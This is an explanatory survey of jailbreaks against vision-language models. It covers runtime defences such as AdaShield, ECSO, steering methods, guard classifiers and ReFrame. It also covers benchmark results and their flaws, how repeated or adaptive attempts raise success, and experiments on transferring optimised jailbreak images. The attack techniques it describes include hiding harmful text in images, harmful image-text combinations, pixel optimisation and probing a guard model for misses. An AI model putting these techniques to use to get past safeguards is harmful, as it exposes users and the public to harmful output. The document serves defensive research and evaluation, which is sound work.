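A model with a high average refusal rate can still be easy to attack, because attackers do not choose requests at random. The model might refuse 99 per cent of the harmful requests in a test and fail on the remaining 1 per cent because they are all presented in the same unusual way. An attacker who discovers that presentation can use it every time.

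## Safeguards applied while the model runs

Retraining a model after each new jailbreak is slow, and a business that rents access to a closed model usually cannot change its parameters. Developers can also protect a model while it runs by adding safety instructions to a request, converting the request's image into text, adjusting the model's internal state, or screening requests and answers with a separate classifier. All of these safeguards take some extra work, and most can make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

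### Added safety instructions

*AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) protects a model by putting extra text before each request. The fixed version of this text is an instruction to check the image for harmful writing or objects and to consider the image and request together. If they are harmful, the model should answer "I am sorry"; otherwise, it should carry out the request. Without the instruction to carry out harmless requests, CogVLM's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images, fell from 45.9 to 14.3.

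The adaptive version chooses from a pool of instructions. To build the pool, a second language model rewrites the instruction each time the protected model answers a harmful training request. The system stores each successful instruction $P_i$ with the request that produced it. When a new request arrives, CLIP converts its image and text into a vector $z$, and the system looks for the stored request with the most similar vector $z_i$:

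$$i^* = \arg\max_i \cos(z, z_i), \qquad \text{add } P_{i^*} \text{ only if } \cos(z, z_{i^*}) > 0.7.$$

A question about who wrote a novel should resemble none of the stored requests, so the model receives it unchanged. A new kind of harmful request may also reach the model unchanged for the same reason. With a pool built only from plainly harmful requests, 27.4 per cent of attacks succeeded in areas where the harm is less obvious, such as legal and financial advice, compared with 16.8 per cent with the full pool.

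On MM-SafetyBench, the fixed instruction lowered the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-13B from 75.8 to 24.4 per cent, and the adaptive version lowered it to 15.2. With MiniGPT-v2, both versions stopped every attack. The fixed instruction also cut the model's MM-Vet score from 14.8 to 1.4, making it almost useless, while the adaptive version kept the score at 13.9. Harmless requests to LLaVA took 1.76 seconds without protection, 2.78 with the fixed instruction and 1.82 with the adaptive one.

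These attack success rates count any reply containing a phrase such as "I am sorry" as safe, and AdaShield tells the model to use that phrase. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) showed that this measure can be misleading. They told models to answer each question and then say "I'm sorry", and this alone made InternVL2 look well defended. Much of AdaShield's benefit still seems real, because when GPT separately judged LLaVA's replies, the attack success rate also fell, from 67.7 to 15.4 per cent with the adaptive version.

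Guo and colleagues also found that the fixed instruction made models refuse to describe harmless pictures. Zou and colleagues offer the explanation that, in most layers, AdaShield's instruction moved the model's internal state towards "unsafe" for harmless and harmful requests alike. The instruction therefore seems to work partly by lowering the refusal threshold.

### Turning the image into text

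Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, tested five open models on harmful typed requests with harmless pictures attached. Four gave harmless replies only about 20 per cent of the time, but without the pictures all five did so nearly 100 per cent of the time. The models were also good at recognising harm in answers they had written. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, correctly classified over 95 per cent of 1,000 answers as safe or unsafe. The team's method, ECSO, uses both findings.

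If a customer sends the bookshop's assistant a photograph of a handwritten question about a novel's ending, an assistant using ECSO first writes an answer as usual and then judges whether that answer is harmful. If the answer is harmless, the customer receives it. If it is harmful, the assistant describes what the request needs from the image, then answers again using this description in place of the image, with an added instruction to be harmless and ethical. The handwritten question is now typed text, and the model has learned to refuse such questions when they are typed.

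ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless replies from 48.8 to 86.4 per cent on MM-SafetyBench's generated images containing text, averaged over eight categories of harm. Removing the image may explain less of this gain than ECSO's name suggests. On the typed requests, ECSO raised the share from about 20 to 91.8 per cent, but a version that kept the image alongside the description still reached 85.6 per cent, so most of that gain must have come from the other steps. Gou and colleagues report that removing the image helped more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is in the image.

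LLaVA wrongly judged its own answers harmful on at most 1.2 per cent of ordinary benchmark questions, and the highest rate for any of the five models was 4.6 per cent. After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, but it is based on a description of the image that may omit details. These benchmarks contain few harmless requests that sound risky, and false alarms could be much more common on such requests.

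ECSO fails if the model does not recognise its own answer as harmful, or if it would also answer the typed version of the request. It could backfire on models that are stricter when an image is attached, because it removes the image. ECSO also slows responses, because the model must check its answer to every request and, if the answer is flagged, describe the image and answer again.

### Adjusting the model's internal state

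Steering methods change the numbers inside the network as it processes a request. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) uses pairs of typed questions, one harmful and one harmless, to find the directions in which the model's internal states differ most. These directions form the rows of a matrix $V$. For an internal state $h$, the product $hV^\top V$ is the part of the state that lies along them. The method has two formulas:

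$$h' = h - hV^\top V, \qquad h^* = h + \alpha\, g\, hV^\top V.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The gate $g$ is 1 if the state lies on the harmful side of the main direction and 0 otherwise. Suppose there is only one direction and the state's position along it is 2. The first formula moves it to 0, which is supposed to remove the image's influence. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the second moves it to 3, which should make a refusal more likely. *VLM-GUARD* does not explain how the two formulas are combined. If the first ran before the second in the same layer, nothing would remain along these directions for the second to amplify.

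On 100 harmful image-and-text requests, steering reportedly reduced the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 72 to 6 per cent. A safety reminder in the prompt did almost as well, reducing it to 10 per cent. For harmful typed questions with a blank image, steering lowered the rate from 34 to 6 per cent, while the reminder lowered it only to 32 per cent. The evaluation measured whether replies were fluent but not whether the model refused harmless questions.

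Zou and colleagues compare each request directly with a text-only version of it. In their method, ShiftDC, the model first writes a caption for the image. It then processes the request once with the image, giving the state $x_v$, and once with the caption, giving $x_t$. If $s$ is the direction from unsafe to safe typed requests, the corrected state is

$$\hat{x} = x_v - \frac{(x_v - x_t)\cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s.$$

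Suppose the state's position along $s$ is 3 with the image and −1 with the caption. The image has moved it 4 units towards "safe", so ShiftDC subtracts 4 and returns it to −1. The rest of the state does not change, so the model keeps the visual information it needs to answer.

The team compared ShiftDC with the two earlier methods. The first two columns of numbers are attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the last two are MM-Vet scores.

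| Safeguard | MM-SafetyBench, pictures with writing | FigStep | MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-Vet, Qwen-VL-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70.5% | 62.4% | 30.5 | 40.9 |
| AdaShield | 45.8% | 12.4% | 27.2 | 29.1 |
| ECSO | 48.8% | 9.7% | 25.4 | 30.3 |
| ShiftDC | 43.6% | 8.5% | 30.4 | 39.7 |

All three methods look weak on MM-SafetyBench because of what the benchmark counts as harmful. In eight of its 13 categories, ShiftDC left attack success at 7 to 18 per cent. The average across all 13 was 43.6 per cent, so the other five must have stayed at about 97 per cent. Those five cover topics such as legal opinions, financial advice and health questions, which models often answer even when asked in text alone. Whether a model should refuse such questions depends on the developer's policy.

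The MM-Vet results for ECSO conflict with those of Gou and colleagues, who found that the method barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's score (30.5 before, 30.6 after). Both teams used the same model and benchmark, so they probably implemented ECSO differently.

ShiftDC made a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, less safe on five of eight tests in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026). On requests whose text and image are each harmless alone but harmful together, the attack success rate rose from 56.7 to 86.5 per cent. One possible reason, from the formula, is that the corrected state always matches the captioned version along $s$. If the caption leaves out the dangerous detail, or the model fails to recognise the captioned request as harmful, ShiftDC carries the same error over to the original request.

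Xiao and colleagues propose another steering method, SRT, which starts from the average difference between harmful typed requests that the model refuses and harmful image-and-text requests that it wrongly answers. About 30 minutes of training on four A100 processors then adjusts this direction so that it has little effect on ordinary questions. The model's own parameters stay fixed. On SIUO, SRT lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe replies from 46.7 to 19.8 per cent and raised the share of replies that were both safe and helpful from 38.2 to 69.9 per cent. The MM-Vet score did not fall, but this is weak evidence that SRT preserves general performance because the team had trained it on all 217 MM-Vet questions. They did not test SRT on harmless requests that sound risky.

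### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A guard classifier is a separate model that checks whether a request or an answer breaks a set of rules. Llama Guard, for example, a text classifier that *VLM-GUARD* uses to judge answers, receives a written policy and a conversation. The policy in that study covers six areas, including violence, criminal planning and self-harm, and lists what an assistant should not do and what it may still discuss. The classifier outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories involved. A developer can then block the request or replace the answer.

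A classifier can screen the request, the answer, or both. Screening the request first avoids generating an answer that nobody will see. Screening the answer checks what the model actually wrote, but it delays the reply. A text-only classifier has a weakness in either position because it never receives the picture. If a customer sends a picture of a cast list and asks "Which of these people did it?", the assistant might reply "The second from the left", and neither sentence looks like a spoiler without the picture.

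Wang and colleagues tested MLLM-Protector, which uses a detector to flag harmful answers and a second model to rewrite them. On MM-SafetyBench, with GPT as the judge, it lowered the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-13B only from 67.7 to 64.7 per cent. In the pornography category, the detector was right only 4.3 per cent of the time. MLLM-Protector also increased the average time for harmless requests from 1.76 to 2.88 seconds, and for harmful ones from 9.40 to 16.03 seconds. Wang and colleagues developed a competing method, and a better-trained detector could do much better.

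Guo and colleagues have a newer text-only model, such as Llama 3.1, check each request before the vision-language model answers it. The checker reads the question and, optionally, a caption of the image. They report less over-refusal than with earlier defences. They also compared two common ways to measure jailbreaks, Llama Guard's verdicts on replies and a keyword check. The two agreed little more often than chance would predict, so at least one must be unreliable.

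Separate classifiers for text and images can miss harmful combinations of the two, which the survey by Li and colleagues treats as a distinct type of risk. The bookshop could use one of each and block a request if either flags it. The image filter has to accept a photograph of a cast list, because a customer might ask who illustrated it. The text filter has to accept "Which of them did it?", because a customer might send a picture of three dogs beside a chewed book. The cast list with that same question would therefore pass both filters, even though the answer would reveal the murderer. Stricter filters could stop it only by blocking every cast list or every such question. A classifier has to process the image and text together to tell these cases apart.

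A classifier that receives both the image and the text may still miss harmful combinations of the two. Xiao and colleagues examined 200 unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL-8B, which also receives both inputs. In 37 per cent, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous detail in the picture. In the other 63 per cent, it responded to the relevant content but did not recognise the danger. In one case, it identified a firearm and then gave tips for swapping its parts. A joint classifier therefore needs training on harmful combinations, because access to the image alone doesn't teach it which ones are dangerous.

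### ReFrame

*ReFrame* (Jiang, Rong and colleagues, August 2026) uses a small local model, normally Qwen3-VL-8B, to examine the image and text together before the main model receives them. The system needs no training. The local model first writes two sets of notes. In a "risk card", it records what the user seems to want, what would be unsafe about a direct answer, and whether the request needs rewriting. In a "utility card", it records which parts of the request are safe to keep, describes the relevant parts of the image, and recommends whether to pass the image on.

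The local model then uses both cards to prepare a request for the main model. If the original request seems safe, ReFrame keeps it, sometimes adding a short note about the picture. If it seems unsafe, ReFrame writes a safer request on the same topic and may withhold the image. For example, if a user sends the cast list and asks "Which of these people did it?", the main model might receive a description of the list and a request to introduce the characters without revealing the ending, instead of the original question.

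The team tested ReFrame with three commercial models. GPT-4o mini scored every reply from 0 to 100 for safety and usefulness, so the figures are average scores, not attack success rates.

| Model | Safety: alone | Safety: with ReFrame | Usefulness: alone | Usefulness: with ReFrame |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.3 | 98.3 | 58.0 | 94.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73.8 | 98.4 | 75.7 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 69.5 | 98.1 | 75.4 | 95.9 |

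Most of the safety gain came from two tests in which the images contain disguised harmful text. On one of them, GPT-4.1's score rose from 23.4 to 99.8. The gain on SIUO was smaller, from 69.6 to 92.1. A one-sentence reminder to consider safety achieved about two-thirds of the SIUO gain, raising the score to 84.3, and added almost no delay.

On MOSSBench's harmless requests, ReFrame raised GPT-4.1's usefulness score from 84.0 to 95.9. But it does not always answer these requests as the user asked them. In one example, a user asks for ideas for decorating a child's study area and includes a photograph of a desk with a grenade-shaped ornament. The risk card marks the request for rewriting. The main model then receives a description of the desk instead of the photograph, along with a request for child-safe decorations that do not resemble weapons. The user gets useful ideas and avoids a needless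 refusal, but cannot get advice that depends on details missing from the description. The usefulness scores may not reflect this problem, because they measure how helpful a reply seems to a judge, not whether the user wanted the question changed.

ReFrame added 0.84 seconds per request, compared with 1.50 for ECSO in the same tests. With ReFrame, GPT-4.1's average accuracy on four ordinary tasks rose from 37.3 to 46.0 per cent, but nearly all of the gain came from POPE. Without ReFrame, GPT-4.1 scored only 35.8 per cent on POPE's yes-or-no questions, worse than guessing, so the test setup may have lowered its score. On the mathematics, physics and computer science tests, ReFrame added at most two correct answers out of 60.

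ReFrame relies on the local model to detect dangerous requests. If the model misses a danger, ReFrame may pass the request on unchanged. If it wrongly flags a safe request, the user may get an answer to a different question. The tests mostly used fixed, single-turn attacks designed without ReFrame in mind. An attacker who knew which local model a company used could download a copy and look for harmful requests that it labels safe. Jiang and colleagues offer no guarantee against attacks adapted to their system.

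### Who can use each safeguard

A company that runs its own model can steer the model's internal state, add instructions that users never see, and screen both requests and answers. It can also combine these safeguards.

A bookshop that rents a closed model through an API has fewer options. It can add a safety instruction to each customer's question, put its own classifiers around the model, or run ReFrame on its own computer. It can also use ECSO, but it would pay for the extra requests for a check, a description and a second answer. It cannot use VLM-GUARD, ShiftDC or SRT, because these methods read and change internal states that the API does not expose.

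The shop's customers cannot switch off safeguards that run on the shop's or the provider's servers. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these safeguards, which leaves only the refusals it learned in training.

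## What jailbreak tests of multimodal models have found

In a 2026 comparison of 16 models on the same requests, jailbreaks succeeded between about 2 and 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Success rates also depend on how researchers build a test and what they count as a failure.

### What makes refusals fail

Some attacks put harmful text inside an image. They get past filters that inspect only typed text, and they show when a model's refusals depend on typed words. Others pair an image of a harmful scene with a neutral question, so the model has to recognise the harm from the image. Most refusal training includes few examples of this kind.

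A harmless image and a harmless text can be harmful in combination. Models fail on such pairs because they assess the image and text largely separately. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,187 pairs of real photographs and texts as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models classified about 90 per cent of pairs correctly when the image and text were both unsafe, but only 20 to 55 per cent when the harm came from the combination alone. In 34 per cent of the errors on combined inputs, the model had classified the image and text correctly when given each separately.

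Attackers can optimise an image for a jailbreak by making fine changes to its pixels. The survey by Li and colleagues describes some attacks that directly raise the probability of harmful text and others that move the image's vectors close to those of harmful content. The benchmarks below contain no such images, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a model resists these attacks.

Multi-turn conversations, like those in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, expose models that assess each message without considering what their earlier answers revealed.

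### Moving the harm from the text into the picture

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most widely used tests. GPT-4 wrote its 1,680 questions, which cover 13 areas that AI companies' usage policies restricted. The researchers then moved each question's key phrase into three versions of a picture: a generated scene, the phrase as text, and both together. This gave 5,040 picture-question pairs.

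The standard for a successful attack depends on the subject area. In eight areas, including fraud and physical harm, an attack succeeds if the reply contains harmful content. In two political areas, it succeeds if the model gives its opinion. In law, finance and health, it succeeds unless the model says it is not qualified and warns of the risks.

These standards strongly affect the overall score. The table gives attack success rates from 2023 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged separately over the eight openly harmful areas and the other five.

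| Areas | No image | Generated scene | Writing in image | Scene and writing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight openly harmful areas | 11.4% | 16.1% | 55.2% | 55.6% |
| Politics, law, finance and health | 88.4% | 92.2% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| All 13 areas | 41.0% | 45.4% | 71.5% | 72.1% |

The pictures made a large difference in the openly harmful areas. In the other five areas, the model already "failed" on 88 per cent of the questions without any picture, so adding pictures could raise that rate by at most 12 percentage points.

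The low rate for scenes is also easy to misread, because a model that cannot work out what a picture refers to gives an irrelevant answer, which counts as safe. Liu and colleagues found such answers in several models and recommended reporting refusals as well as successful attacks.

Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *MME-Safety*. They checked the MM-SafetyBench pairs that use generated scenes and kept only 430 in which the picture and text clearly conveyed the harmful purpose. They then added 129 pairs from SIUO, the benchmark from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025). They expanded the combined set to 3,801 pairs, varied how openly the image and the text revealed the harm, and scored relevance, refusal and severity separately.

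Across 17 models, the share of harmful replies ranged from 11.3 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 55.6 per cent for DeepSeek-VL2. DeepSeek-VL2 refused only 25.1 per cent of the requests, so about a fifth of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful. Irrelevant answers help to explain such replies. When the text looked harmless, making the picture look harmless too lowered the share of relevant replies from 93 to 50.8 per cent. If models give few harmful answers to these subtle requests, it may therefore be partly because they misunderstand them.

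Shi and colleagues also report that reasoning before answering makes models less safe, to varying degrees. The harmful rate rose from 14.7 to 43.7 per cent in Llama 3.2 Vision, but only from 11.3 to 15.3 per cent in Qwen3-VL-235B and from 12.8 to 14.0 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Text jailbreaks with a picture attached

A vision-language model contains a language model, so a jailbreak that works on text-only models may also work on it. To test this in *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 harmful requests covering 16 safety policies and used known text jailbreaks to produce 89,940 prompts. They ran the prompts on eight text-only models, used Llama Guard to judge whether each reply was harmful, and kept the 5,000 prompts that worked on the most models. They then paired each prompt separately with a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated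 picture, which gave 20,000 test cases. Another 8,000 cases use image-based attacks.

The text jailbreaks had high success rates on the ten open models the team tested in 2024. They worked whether the picture was blank, noise or an unrelated photograph. The team had selected the strongest prompts, so the rates are higher than a typical text jailbreak would achieve. If the picture hardly matters, the 20,000 cases are closer to 5,000 attacks repeated four times than to 20,000 separate tests.

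Later studies have used JailBreakV mainly to evaluate defences. Before any added safety training, the attack success rate was 44.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model, and 18.6 per cent for the slightly older InternVL2.5-8B. These rates come from different experiments, so the lower one is not evidence that InternVL is safer.

JailBreakV changes the wording and the image without fully separating their effects. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, designed a test that does separate them. They combined 272 harmful goals with six styles of wording, five kinds of related picture and two ways of giving the instruction (typed or written in the image):

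$$272 \times 6 \times 5 \times 2 = 16{,}320.$$

Each of 16 models received all 16,320 requests. GPT-5 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as a successful attack. The average attack success rate was 72.2 per cent for GLM-4.1V-9B, 59.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 19.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 2.2 per cent, and GLM-4.6V had the highest, at 78.4. The team accessed both as online services. GPT-5's rate may be less reliable because GPT-5 scored its own replies.

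Wording had the largest effect of the factors an attacker can vary while keeping the same goal. Success rates for the most and least effective styles differed by more than 40 percentage points. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded 34.8% of the time without an image and 43.2% to 47.7% of the time with a related image. Wang and colleagues suggest that some images make a request seem legitimate.

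Blank images, noise and nature photographs raised the rate by at most 2.2 points. This fits the JailBreakV finding that unrelated pictures make little difference, but opposite changes in individual models, like those Zhang and colleagues found with blank images, can cancel out in an average.

On average, attacks succeeded less often when the instruction was written in the image (40.6 per cent) than when it was typed (50.7 per cent). Excluding the written instructions that models misunderstood, about 4 per cent of them, raised the image rate only to 42.3 per cent. In 2023, by contrast, putting text in the image sharply raised the success rate against LLaVA-1.5. The change suggests that refusals now carry over better to text in images, although the two tests used different requests.

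### Testing harmful combinations

In *HoliSafe*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark that covers every combination of harmful and harmless images and text. They took about two-thirds of their 6,689 images from existing safety datasets and generated the rest. People and GPT-4o labelled the images, and GPT-4o wrote questions and answers for them. Of the resulting image-and-question pairs, 4,031 are for testing and the rest are for training.

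An attack counts as successful if the judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decides that the tested model complied with an unsafe request. When the image, the text and their combination are all harmless, the team instead measures how often the model wrongly refuses. The table shows attack success rates for four models from 2025 and, for comparison, the older LLaVA-1.5.

| Model | Only the combination harmful | Harmful image, harmless text | Harmless image, harmful text | Both harmful | Average |
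|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 91.2% | 70.9% | 75.9% | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.0% | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.6% | 57.4% | 54.7% | 52.2% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.0% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 81.2% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 29.7% | 58.2% |

The averages for Gemma and Qwen are recalculated from the four rates because the published averages seem to be swapped. All five models did worst when the image and text were harmful only in combination. The four newer models also answered more often when the harm was in the image than when it was in the text.

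HoliSafe is a weak test of over-refusal. A LLaVA model trained on VLGuard refused only 1.3 per cent of HoliSafe's harmless requests, so those requests probably include few of the borderline cases that such models wrongly refuse.

It is also unclear how much HoliSafe measures understanding of the image. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) had 14 open models score how risky HoliSafe's requests were, with and without the images. Each pair in the comparison shared one image, so the safe and unsafe cases differed only in the question. Seven models distinguished safe from unsafe requests better without the image. The best text-only score was 0.914, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

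Researchers found that image size often indicates the correct answer in the part of MSSBench that uses photographs and ordinary questions, because its unsafe photographs came from the web and tended to be larger than the safe ones. A rule based only on image size classified 82.3 per cent of the cases correctly, equalling or beating six of the seven commercial models tested. The two best open models hardly changed their rankings when the researchers made all the images the same size, so they were not relying on size, but the benchmark would not detect a model that was.

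A model that can identify the more dangerous of two pictures may still not warn the user. Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe picture a higher risk score than the safe one in 92 per cent of 150 pairs. But when it answered the questions normally, it mentioned a risk for 55 per cent of the unsafe pictures and 45 per cent of the safe ones.

### Why success rates from different papers are not comparable

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an attack success rate of 44.3 per cent on JailBreakV, 59.5 per cent on MMJailBench and 58.6 per cent on HoliSafe. On HoliSafe, its rate rises to 75.3 per cent with GPT-4o as the judge and to 86.9 per cent with a check for refusal phrases. Each rate depends on the judge and the requests, so none is the model's true rate.

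Models used as judges can disagree widely about the same replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted 20.8 per cent of its own HoliSafe replies as successful attacks, while GPT-4o counted 40.0 per cent of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash 40.9 per cent. Claude's bias towards its own answers is unlikely to be the main reason, because it also gave lower rates to other models, including GPT-4o (28.5 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent when GPT-4o judged itself). All the judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.96, so rankings within one study can be more reliable than the percentages.

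Papers may also use different judging methods for the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge MM-SafetyBench replies, while *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) used keyword matching. *ELITE* (2025) reports that automated judging in many safety benchmarks is not always reliable. *SafeBench* (2024) addresses similar concerns by having several language models deliberate like a jury.

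The requests differ too, and developers may reasonably disagree about which ones a model should refuse. In the tests by Palaskar and colleagues, GPT-4o classified 93.9 per cent of MM-SafetyBench inputs as unsafe, but GPT-5 classified only 54.4 per cent that way. These figures measure how the models classified inputs, not how often they were jailbroken. GPT-5 may miss more harm, or it may treat many of the requests as acceptable to answer.

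An attack's success rate should also be compared with the rate without the attack. Attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B in MM-SafetyBench succeeded 72.1 per cent of the time, but the pictures added only about 31 percentage points of that. The instructions given to a model can matter as much. When Palaskar and colleagues changed only how they instructed Gemini 1.5, its refusals of unsafe requests fell from 90.8 to 53.9 per cent, and its refusals of borderline requests fell from 62.4 to 10.4 per cent.

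*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) fixes 100 forbidden behaviours, the attacker's access, the system instructions and the scoring to make results comparable across tests of text-only models. Multimodal tests need to specify the same details, along with the images and their resolution.

Despite these problems, the tests show that people can circumvent refusal training, but not that every harmful answer is accurate or useful. HoliSafe measures compliance, JailBreakV's judge labels a reply harmful or harmless, and MMJailBench requires substantial help with the harmful goal. MME-Safety adds a severity score, but wrong instructions written confidently could still look severe. None of these measures checks whether the instructions would work.

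### Repeated attempts

A low success rate for one attempt can still leave an attacker with a good chance over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds 2 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

$$1-0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

That is about 87 per cent. A person needs only one useful answer, provided that they can recognise it and nobody blocks them first.

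Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model always answers 2 per cent of requests and always refuses the rest, repeating each request 100 times leaves the success rate at 2 per cent. Changing the wording or the picture may help an attacker more than repetition, so testers need to record how successes are distributed across requests.

MMJailBench tested each of 272 harmful goals in 60 versions. Someone who tried all 60 against GPT-5 would have obtained a harmful answer for at least 16 per cent of the goals, compared with about 2 per cent for a single version of each. The minimum follows from two results. The attack success rates in the nine areas of harm imply 346 successes in total, and the success rates of individual goals differed by at most 13.3 percentage points, or eight versions out of 60. Unless every goal succeeded at least once, no goal can therefore have succeeded more than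 eight times, so the 346 successes must have covered at least 44 goals.

### Attackers who adapt to a defence

Developers usually test a defence on existing attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence can look for inputs that it misses. The few tests of such targeted attacks described so far show that training can help but doesn't stop all of them. New optimised images still drew more toxic answers from the VLGuard-trained models of Zong and colleagues, and rephrased questions often got past the VLGuard-trained model that Chen and colleagues tested.

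A defence can also do much worse on another benchmark even when no attack has been adapted to that defence. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a VLGuard-trained LLaVA had an average attack success rate of 10.2 per cent on MM-SafetyBench, but 63.7 per cent on HoliSafe's harmful images with harmless text. Their own SafeLLaVA-7B, trained on HoliSafe, had a rate of 22.3 per cent on the same HoliSafe inputs, but it still gave unsafe answers to about 30 per cent of VLSBench requests.

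Training and testing on the same dataset can make a defence look more general than it is. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) describes a detector trained on HoliSafe and also tested on two benchmarks kept out of training. This checks whether the detector handles unfamiliar requests, but an attacker can also study the detector and search for its mistakes.

### Audio and video

Most available results concern still images. For video, *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) evaluates a defence on Video-SafetyBench, which contains 4,590 video-question pairs in 13 categories of harm. Omni-SafetyBench tests models that accept both sound and pictures. It presents the same harmful requests through different combinations of inputs and checks whether the model treats them consistently. SafeBench's developers say their benchmark can also be extended to audio.

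Image results are only a rough guide to how these models will behave with video and audio. A model such as Kimi K2.5 processes video frames with the same encoder as still images, so it could miss harmful scenes in both. But video can also convey harm through the order of events, which tests with single images cannot capture. A model that refuses a typed request may not refuse it when spoken, since its speech training may have included few refusals. Developers need to compare typed, spoken and filmed versions of the same request.

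## Experiments on moving image jailbreaks between open models

An optimised image can threaten a model with secret parameters only if it transfers from a model with public ones. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested for such transfer among more than 40 open models. Their images jailbroke every model they were optimised against but almost never worked on any other.

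### Why transfer seemed likely

Altered images had long transferred between image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that images meant to cause any wrong label often worked on other classifiers, but images meant to cause one particular wrong label rarely produced that label on other classifiers unless the researchers built them using several classifiers at once. Some of these targeted images also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data the researchers did not know. A jailbreak is closer to the targeted case because the model has to give a harmful answer, not just any wrong one.

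Text jailbreaks had transferred too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG, a method that uses open models to search for text strings that prevent refusals. Some of the strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) later found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. Still, a vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model, and attacks had transferred among models of each kind.

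### A family of models that differ in one respect

To learn what transfer depends on, researchers need models that differ in only one respect. Most of the models in the study come from Prismatic, a suite that Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues built to compare design choices (*Prismatic VLMs*, 2024). They reproduced LLaVA-1.5 and varied the image encoder, the language model, the training data, the length of training or the number of training stages. They also fixed the random starting values and the order of the training examples, which removes two sources of accidental difference.

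Schaeffer and colleagues added 18 models by pairing each of six newer language models, including Llama 3 Instruct and Gemma Instruct, with three choices of image encoder. All six language models had received safety training, which several of the language models in the original Prismatic suite lacked. But no Prismatic model had multimodal safety training. The only safety examples in the suite's standard training data were refusals within a set of 40,000 text conversations.

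For each attack, the team adjusted the pixels of a single image to make harmful answers more probable across a collection of requests. They used three collections, the largest with 48,000 training examples on 51 harmful topics, and tested each image on requests left out of the optimisation. They call an image universal if it works on many different requests, even if only on one model.

Claude 3 Opus rated the replies from 1 for safe to 5 for both harmful and useful to someone trying to cause harm. The team rescaled the rating $r$ to a score between 0 and 100 per cent:

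$$s = \frac{r-1}{4} \times 100\%.$$

An average rating of 4.5 gives a score of 87.5 per cent. A score of 50 per cent could mean that half the replies were fully harmful or that all of them were moderately harmful, so the score is not an attack success rate. Replies must be useful to count as jailbreaks, which excludes gibberish that a check for refusal phrases would count. The researchers also tried two safety classifiers as judges but left out the results because they often disagreed with the classifiers' verdicts.

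They compared each optimised image with the same image before optimisation. This matters because attaching any image can change how often a model refuses, as Zhang and colleagues found with blank images.

### One source model, then eight

The team first optimised images against 30 models, one model at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised against in fewer than 500 steps. This took about as long whether or not the underlying language model had safety training, so that training did little to slow an attacker with access to the parameters.

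None of these pictures jailbroke any of the other models, even when the source and target shared a language model or an image encoder, and whether the optimisation began from a photograph or from random noise. Prismatic's standard training leaves the encoder frozen, so two models with the same encoder compute the same vectors from the same picture. If the picture jailbreaks only one of them, the difference must arise later, in the connector or the language model.

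Optimising adversarial images against several classifiers at once had improved transfer in 2016, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried the same approach with three groups of eight vision-language models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, and this took about as many rounds of optimisation as jailbreaking one. But the images failed on every model outside the group, even after much longer optimisation. The researchers conjecture that eight models are too few to constrain an image, because it has so many adjustable values.

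Text jailbreaks can transfer between Prismatic models, although image jailbreaks had failed to do so. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised strings of text on two Prismatic models at a time and tested them, without any image, on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the target.

### Transfer between near-copies

The team next tested transfer among nine nearly identical models, where it should be easiest. One served as the reference, and each of the others differed from it in a single detail of training. All nine started with the same CLIP encoder, 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model and random connector values. The table shows the results for an image built on the reference model, where it scored about 87.5 per cent.

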